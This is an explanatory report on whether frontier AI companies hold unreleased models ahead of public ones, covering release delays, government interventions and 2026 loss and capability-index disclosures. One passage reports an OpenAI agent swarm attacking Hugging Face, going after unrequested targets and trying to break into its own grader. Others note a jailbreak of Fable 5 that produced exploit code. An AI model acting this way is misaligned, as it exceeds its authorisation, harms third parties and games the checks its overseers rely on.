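# Is AI research further ahead than the public knows, and do industry calls for regulation show it?

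## The suspicion and the terms needed to examine it

The heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have asked governments to regulate the technology their companies build and sell. Some listeners infer that these people must have seen a system more powerful than anything available to the public. Elon Musk gave people reason to suspect this as early as 2017, when he told a meeting of US governors, according to Fortune (2017), that he had "access to the very most cutting edge AI" and that people should be concerned. The suspicion returned in November 2023, after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave only vague reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen asked "what did Ilya see?", referring to Ilya Sutskever, who had told Altman of the dismissal. Musk replied, as Fortune (2023) reported, that something must have scared Sutskever.

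In 2026 the requests became more frequent and more detailed. They came from frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models, and from their staff. A letter in July asked the US government to make sure the world could slow AI development later if necessary. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* listed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress now and for governments to make every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to its own staff's. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, asked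 for limits on how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the suspicion runs as follows:

1. The leaders of frontier companies know more about AI than the public does.
2. They ask governments to put rules on their own product.
3. Nobody would ask for that without having seen something alarming.
4. The systems that the public can use are not alarming enough to explain the request, so the companies must have something they have not disclosed.

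The claim about knowledge is sound. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and they quoted the International AI Safety Report on how little outsiders know about what happens to such systems there. Companies publish long documents about their models, but they write these themselves. Amodei concedes in the September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

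The companies have publicly asked for rules, though their requests are narrower than headlines suggest. The July letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training. Still, the behaviour is odd enough to need explaining. Gizmodo (2023) remarked three years earlier that regulation would ostensibly get in these companies' way, so either their executives really care about society or something more cynical is going on.

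The uncertain step is assuming that the request is a reaction to something the speaker has observed, when a forecast could equally have prompted it. The July signatories feared that AI that speeds up its own development could outpace the people building it. Someone can have that fear about systems that do not exist yet.

The argument also works only if whatever the speaker saw is still secret. Amodei gives two reasons for his September appeal, both public. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, and outside investigators published an account of it.

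This second reason gives the suspicion some support. In the blog post *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026), a user of Anthropic's models, points out that OpenAI itself described the model leading the attack as a research model never meant for release. Vonk concludes that warnings come from the companies and not from their customers because "we never see the models that prompt the concern". The public knew about the attack but could not use or examine the model. This is a real gap in knowledge, but a much smaller one than an undisclosed breakthrough would create.

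The reasoning has another gap, which is that a developer may be alarmed by a model's conduct rather than its ability. In Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack, the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He worries about a later swarm with the same faults and greater skill. A company could therefore be hiding something alarming, such as a run of bad behaviour in tests, without being any further ahead in research than the public thinks.

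### How a model is made

Knowing what a company makes, and in what order, helps us say what it might be hiding. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the network a broad command of language, facts and computer code. Developers measure the computation used in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

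They follow the model's progress through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and its loss on a whole text is the average over the tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, when the loss is computed with natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better prediction.

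A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is unreliable at carrying out tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes it better at them. The developer gives the model tasks, lets it make many attempts, and rewards those that succeed. On a programming task, for instance, software can run the model's code and check the output. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and those like the failed ones less likely. Current models get much of their skill at long chains of reasoning, and at working as agents, from this stage.

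The next stage is testing. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and add safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. In practice the stages overlap, and developers often go back to training when they find a fault during testing.

By the time testing begins, the company has a working model that the public does not, so some delay before release is normal. The company's leaders also learn about its progress well before there is a product. A lower pretraining loss than expected might persuade them that a much stronger model is on its way, while the model itself can still do very little useful work. They would then know something that outsiders do not, but would not yet have a powerful system to conceal.

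### Benchmarks and capability indices

Claims that one model is "ahead" of another usually rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is commonly the share of tasks the model completes. In an article on how hard AI progress has become to see, Time gave the example of a benchmark of real-world coding tasks, on which models had gone from failing at simple fixes to solving most of the set.

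Such scores have known weaknesses. A benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they solve nearly all of its questions. If the questions have leaked into the training text, the score partly reflects memorization. Each benchmark also covers a narrow range of skills, so a company can choose benchmarks on which its model does well.

A capability index deals with some of this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic computes an internal version, the AECI. The statistical method resembles the one used for school exams that come in several versions. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using the values that best reproduce all the scores. Success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one, and two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were not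 tested on all the same benchmarks.

An index makes it possible to measure the internal-public gap, which is how far the best model inside a company is ahead of the best one the public can use. The gap can be expressed in index points, or in months, based on how long models have recently taken to gain that many points. When progress speeds up, the same number of points corresponds to fewer months. Neither figure measures danger directly, because an index records how well a model does the tasks it is given, not what it would do unasked.

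### Internal deployment

An internal model is a trained model that a company's staff can use but the public cannot. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and they note that the internal version may run with different safeguards and wider permissions than anything sold to customers. They consider AI research the most valuable internal use, because a model that speeds up a company's researchers may help it get its next model sooner. They also think companies will probably use some systems only internally, possibly for those systems' entire working lives.

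Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude now wrote most of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That disclosure alone does not show how much of the code unreleased models wrote, because staff can also use the versions of Claude that customers buy. In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). This rule is more telling, because a company would hardly need it unless it expected to put new models to that use very early.

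Internal deployment is thus an openly acknowledged practice, even where its details are secret.

### Three meanings of "further advanced"

People who say AI research is "further advanced than the public knows" may mean any of three things, some of which would be much more surprising than others.

The mildest version of the suspicion is that a company has a finished model it has not yet released. The company may still need to test it, may lack the computing power to serve it to customers, or may have decided to keep it back. It may have built the model with familiar methods and more computing power, and outsiders may have predicted the model's abilities quite well from the trend.

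Or the speaker may mean that a company has an unpublished method, such as a better way of choosing training text or running RL. Such a secret can exist without an internal-public gap, since millions of people may use a model every day while its maker withholds the technique that made it good. A company can also have a far stronger model in testing that it made using only published ideas.

The boldest meaning is a secret programme years ahead of anything known. People often have something like this in mind when they speak of what a company "really has". The company would have to make a series of advances, each building on the last, rather than just one unreleased model or clever technique, and it would have to hide the results, the researchers and the computers throughout.

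Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that some of these models worry the companies' own employees. But the existence of unreleased models is not evidence for a secret programme. Any company finishes a model before selling it, so it would have unreleased models with or without such a programme. Better evidence for a secret programme would be a result that known methods could not have produced, or large amounts of computing power that no known project accounts for.

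The two ideas are easily confused in practice. Vonk writes that what runs in the laboratory is "a generation ahead" of the public product, citing OpenAI's research model and a variant of a public Anthropic model that only approved organisations may use. The research model is a fair example, but the variant is weaker support, because a company can restrict a version of a model for having fewer safeguards, even if the research behind it is no more advanced. Vonk says that every laboratory works this way and does not claim that there is a secret programme, but a reader who remembers only that the public is "behind" could easily infer one.

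### Three readings of a call for regulation

People who hold this suspicion see a company's call for regulation as a sign that it has a system or result it has not revealed, and that this prompted its leaders to speak. The call could also be explained in two other ways.

The self-interest reading is that a company asks for rules because it expects to gain from asking. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists the usual versions of this view in order to reject them. A company may call its product dangerous as a form of advertising, since an AI capable of threatening humanity must also be capable of office work. It may want to draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing. Or it may want regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, for instance by shutting out smaller competitors. ITPro's *Why are AI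 innovators pushing so hard for regulation?* adds that companies that expect a crackdown anyway may keep lawmakers talking in the hope of softening it. A company could have any of these motives without having a hidden model.

On the precautionary reading, the speaker sincerely expects AI to become dangerous and wants rules in place beforehand. Public information and a view of where the trend leads can be enough to support that position. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Alexander traces Amodei's concern back to a debate in 2013, so a model finished in 2026 cannot have been its original cause. But a concern that old does not explain why the warnings became so much more urgent in 2026. The reason may have been the public events that Amodei cites, things seen only inside the companies, or both.

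These readings can all be true at once. A company might have a model stronger than the one it sells, and its head might honestly believe that the model after that could do great harm. The company might also profit from a licensing law because its smaller rivals could not afford to comply. If its head asked for such a law, undisclosed capability, precaution and self-interest would all contribute to the request, and the head might not know which mattered most.

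Public argument often treats the readings as mutually exclusive. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry itself. Even if he is right, that does not show what models the industry has. X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the companies' motives may be self-serving but warn that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic. Showing that the companies are not acting out of self-interest would not show that they are hiding something either. If Alexander is right that there is no corporate plot, precaution could still explain why the companies ask for rules, even if they have no secret system.

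## Why a model exists inside a company before the public sees it

After pretraining, a model still has to go through reinforcement learning and safety testing, and the company has to find enough computing power to serve customers. Staff usually start using the model partway through this work. Selected outside organisations often get it next, before the public, and any of these stages can delay the release.

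### The stages of release

A company may decide during RL that the training itself is unsafe. An agent in training can run commands on real computers, so a skilled one can do damage long before its release. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and improved their monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause affected the model released in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also held back some larger RL runs, meant for later versions of Astra, until it had set stricter security rules. It restarted a large one on August 28.

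Safety testing takes longer if the results are worse than expected. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, confirmed the rating on September 1, and released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. The public therefore learned that Astra might have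 this ability almost four weeks before it could use the model.

Staff can start using a model while testing continues. Anthropic gave its staff broad access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on February 24, 2026. It first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour because it feared the model might damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, this was the company's first such review. The review delayed staff access by a day, while customers would wait weeks or months. Anthropic's later 14-day rule extends the delay for one kind of internal use.

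Some models never leave this stage. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than the best model it had released, which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company said it trains many exploratory versions of models with no intention of releasing them (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) described another model, about as capable as the Mythos models, that Anthropic did not expect its own staff to use widely. So an unreleased model is not always a product that the company is holding back.

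Companies often give a model to selected outsiders before they sell it generally. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the companies. A fair number of people outside a company may therefore know a model well before the public can use it.

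Before general release, a company needs safeguards that work for a very large number of users, some of them hostile. Before GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The searches used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single AI chip, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to partners Anthropic trusted. So even after a release, the public may not have access to everything a model can do.

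### How long GPT-4, o1 and Mythos took

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvement before the release. If both figures are right, this work took up most of the wait. Throughout the wait, OpenAI's staff knew the new model was a bigger step than outsiders had reason to expect.

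OpenAI's work on reasoning took longer to reach the public. In November 2023 the press reported, sometimes with alarm, on an OpenAI project called Q*. In September 2024 the company released o1, which it had trained with RL to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Buck and Anders treat Q* and o1 as the same work and conclude that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the dates support. They show that OpenAI had research under way in November 2023, but it may have needed much of the next ten months to turn it into a usable model. OpenAI probably kept a promising method, not a finished o1, from the public for the whole period. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method, which would mean that even people keeping a secret can misjudge how far ahead it puts them.

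The public learned about Mythos Preview long before it could use a comparable model. On March 26, about a month after staff got the model, Fortune told Anthropic that a draft announcement was in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic had left it there by mistake, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company then confirmed the model existed and said early-access customers were already trying it. Anthropic published the system card, with detailed test results, on April 7. That was six weeks after staff first had access, slightly longer than the one month that Buck and Anders give.

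Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. It said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, which would help attackers as well as defenders. The company acknowledged in a footnote to the system card that its formal safety policy did not require this restriction. Cost may also have mattered. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in leaked drafts that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

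Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Staff had first used Mythos Preview fifteen weeks earlier.

These three cases don't establish a steady fall in delays, from seven or ten months to less than four, because each delay is counted from a different point. The count starts at the end of pretraining for GPT-4, at a press report for o1, and at the first wide use by staff for Mythos. The Mythos delay would be longer if counted from the end of pretraining. Buck and Anders do believe that delays have shortened, because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish testing them. They doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

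### Washington's interventions in summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice kept a new model from most or all of the public for a few weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

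The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It later tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. Also by Anthropic's account, government testers had examined its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

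On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Users got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days without it. It came with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies the next day. By then it had been showing the model to officials for a month, according to Axios'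 *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested it further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general public got GPT-5.6 on July 9, about two weeks after the first partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

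Anthropic had to obey an order, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request, though it is unclear how free it was to refuse. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that companies needed no such permission and pointed to a June 2 executive order that bars compulsory federal licensing of AI releases. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described both episodes as improvised regulation that cybersecurity fears had forced on officials.

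Both companies objected to how the government had acted. OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It did not think the June order met that standard.

These interventions widened the gap between what the companies had and what the public could use, but they hid very little. Both companies had announced their models by name, and Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for three days before it became unavailable. Officials had known about GPT-5.6 for weeks before its launch. After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. Such previews may delay release further,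 but they also make it more likely that someone outside the company knows what its unreleased model can do.

### Reasons to hold a model back and reasons to release it

Delays before release may become longer, or permanent, once models can do much of the work of AI research. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, having invited 182. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

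Field and colleagues also report that more participants, 17 of 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. That is a looser prediction, since a company could move in this direction and still sell most of its models.

The participants' reasons, with the number of interviews in which each came up, were as follows:

| Reasons to keep such models internal | Interviews | Reasons to release them | Interviews |
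|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and the spread of capabilities | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of the model in customers' specialised work | 4 |
| | | Difficulty of keeping secrets | 3 |

The two most common reasons for secrecy reinforce each other. Selling access to a model that is good at AI research helps a company's competitors do that research, and serving those customers takes chips the company could have used for its own research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. If that is even roughly right, a company short of chips would have to charge customers a great deal before selling access became a better use of its chips than research.

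Selling access also exposes a model to distillation, because competitors can collect its answers and train their own models on them. One PhD student expected companies to avoid this by keeping their largest model private and selling cheaper models distilled from it. Keeping a model private offers less protection against theft, since the weights are on the company's computers whether or not it sells access. OpenAI's precautions with Astra in August, while the model was still internal, included stronger protection and encryption of its weights.

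A startup founder in the study, however, thought people overrated the chance of lasting secrecy. The founder argued that frontier companies need to raise roughly another $20 billion a year, so they must show investors growing revenue, and holding a model back is expensive when competitors are selling theirs. A researcher at a frontier company added that AI companies know little about most other fields, so they may gain more by selling to experts in those fields than by doing all the work themselves. Recruitment may also discourage secrecy, if researchers prefer to join a company whose results they can see.

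Participants mentioned employees who change jobs, espionage, and other companies making the same discovery independently. These make a secret harder to keep but, unlike commercial pressures, do not necessarily get a model to customers sooner. The Mythos leak ended Anthropic's silence about the model, but the public still waited until June for anything comparable.

Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and found ten of them through recommendations and professional contacts. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants by whether they expected secrecy or release. The percentages describe only 20 people, so they can't be taken as the opinion of the whole field. The participants' reasons are more useful, because later events have tested some of them.

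Those events have not settled the disagreement. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, but it called the model exploratory and did not say it wanted to deny competitors a research tool. Anthropic and OpenAI also both released models stronger than anything the public had used before. The prediction about governments has been the least accurate so far. Participants who raised it expected officials to stop companies from keeping powerful models to themselves, but in summer 2026 officials held back releases instead. Officials did get early access for the government, as some participants had also predicted.

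Competition is probably the strongest pressure to release a model, but it depends on the leading companies staying close together. Buck and Anders argue that if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it safely ahead, that company would have less need to release its best model, and outsiders could fall much further behind.

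## How far unreleased models are ahead in late 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had to estimate how far internal models were ahead of public ones from leaks, release dates and reports on models the companies had already announced. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of models they had not released. Based on those measurements, the best internal models were roughly two to six months ahead of the best public ones. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the company, the measure used, and how fast public models are assumed to be improving.

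### The two disclosures

OpenAI published first, on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards, and provided OpenAI's measurements as a start. He acknowledged that these would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an internal model from November. The internal model's loss is 0.029 lower than Astra's, which is about a fifth of the drop of about 0.15 from GPT-4 to Astra. In natural logarithms, a difference of 0.029 means that the internal model typically gives the correct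 next token about 3% more probability than Astra does.

Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss curve of Anthropic's models, together with their scores on AECI, the company's capability index. Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. The charts include three internal models, and 机器之心 lists these values:

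| Model | Month in 2026 | Who can use it | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Public | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Public | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | Staff | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Public | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | Staff | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | Public | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | Staff | 0.225 | 186.3 |

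Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), although 机器之心 gives September in one passage. Kaplan confirms in a caption that the November internal model, which has the lowest loss, is the strongest Anthropic currently uses in-house. A stronger one could still be in training, although Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model for at least six weeks. Both companies measured their own models and chose which to report, so the figures are a minimum for what they have.

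### Converting a lead into months

Anthropic's best public score rose 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, or 1.9 points a month. The November internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, so public models would need about 3.6 months to catch up at that rate.

The same calculation on pretraining loss gives a longer lead, of about 6.5 months. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations in April, had a loss of 0.250. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 0.237, a fall of 0.013 in seven months. The internal model's loss is another 0.012 lower, a fall that would take about 6.5 months at that rate.

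Both results assume that public models will keep improving at the recent rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay used a faster trend of 29 points a year, from a chart in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At that rate, the 6.9-point lead shrinks to 2.9 months.

Public models have since caught up with the August internal model, so its lead can be measured without assuming anything about future progress. Opus 5.5 passed its AECI score in September, about a month later, but no public model matched its loss until Fable 5.2 in November. No public model from Anthropic has yet matched the September internal model on either measure.

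The internal model's AECI lead over the best public one grew from 1.2 points in August to 4.4 in September and 6.9 in November. The August lead was similar to those dprkay found for earlier internal models on METR's chart, which were about 1.6 or 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress. The lead in loss hardly changed between August and November, going from 0.010 to 0.012. Anthropic apparently already had its pretraining advantage by August and later got more benchmark performance out of it. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and an internal lead rises and falls with the timing of releases. Still, the November lead is strikingly large given that Anthropic had just released its best public model that month.

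### Why loss and AECI give different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting month. Loss did not change between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June, so including those months lowers the average rate of improvement and lengthens the estimated lead. Measured from June, as the AECI figure is, loss fell by 0.0026 a month, which puts the internal model 4.6 months ahead instead of 6.5. The losses are given to only three decimal places and differ so little that rounding alone could put the June-based figure anywhere from about 3.9 to 5.4 months.

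The rest of the disagreement probably has to do with what each yardstick leaves out. Pretraining loss, as Kaplan stresses, does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models show how much that can matter:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while AECI rose by 22 points, largely because of RL on long reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, predicted text much better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on AECI. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although all three had losses of about 0.279.

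These figures also show how a real lead could go unnoticed. If OpenAI had published only its losses in the summer of 2024, the unreleased o1 would have looked no better than GPT-4o, though it was 15.5 AECI points ahead. OpenAI's lead of 0.029 in November 2026 has the same limitation, because Anthropic has no index score for that internal model and could not include it in its chart. RL may have taken the model further ahead than its loss suggests.

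Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much of AI progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download, and fitted their scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, to their release dates and the loss of their underlying pretrained models. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) came from improvements that loss does not measure. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to frontier companies' closed models.

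Three METR researchers suggested another reason in a note of December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how effectively they use a long output. A model that can reason productively for longer will do better on benchmarks, even if it hardly improves at predicting any single token. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

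Anthropic's public models gained 4.7 points on the index from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while loss fell by only 0.002, so most of the gain must have come after pretraining. The gap in loss between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model is much larger, but the internal model gains about 0.58 points for each 0.001 drop in loss, compared with about 0.73 for public models between June and November. Anthropic may not have finished training the internal model, or the index may not rise in proportion to the drop in loss.

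AECI is the better measure of what the internal model can do now, so 3.6 months is the fairer estimate of Anthropic's present lead. The loss figure is more useful for judging what the company could build on the same base. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

Anthropic's internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.732. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not their loss values, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. One company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict.

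The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can also change the average loss per token. Suppose a model's losses over a passage add up to 80. If the tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens, the average loss is 0.8. If another tokenizer divides it into 80 longer tokens, the average is 1.0, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

AECI is closer to a common scale. On Anthropic's chart, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one. This probably favours Claude. It may also make the gap between internal and public models look slightly smaller than it is, if customers can't run Fable 5.2 in the configuration Anthropic tested.

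### The bend in OpenAI's curve

For OpenAI, the choice of rate matters even more, because its models' pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss curve, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The unreleased model's lead of 0.029 over Astra equals about 2.2 months of progress at the new rate, or almost 16 months at the old rate.

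METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If the old rate stays at 0.022 a year, that range puts OpenAI's lead at 1.6 to 4 months.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. If it has lately trained its models on more code, they would be especially good at predicting this text, and the curve would exaggerate their general improvement. OpenAI also admits that the sample is small. The post expresses doubt that the bend is an artefact, but raises a concern about the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published losses don't correct for longer tokens, they would hide some of the progress made around 2024.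 This could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could not produce the steep fall itself.

Ivanov's work provides some evidence against the objection that code gives a misleading picture. Ivanov measured the open-weight models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the main result. OpenAI's own models could still be an exception.

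Even if the bend is real, OpenAI's models did not suddenly start gaining abilities seven times faster. METR points out that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster this year, but the change is less clear, partly because it was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

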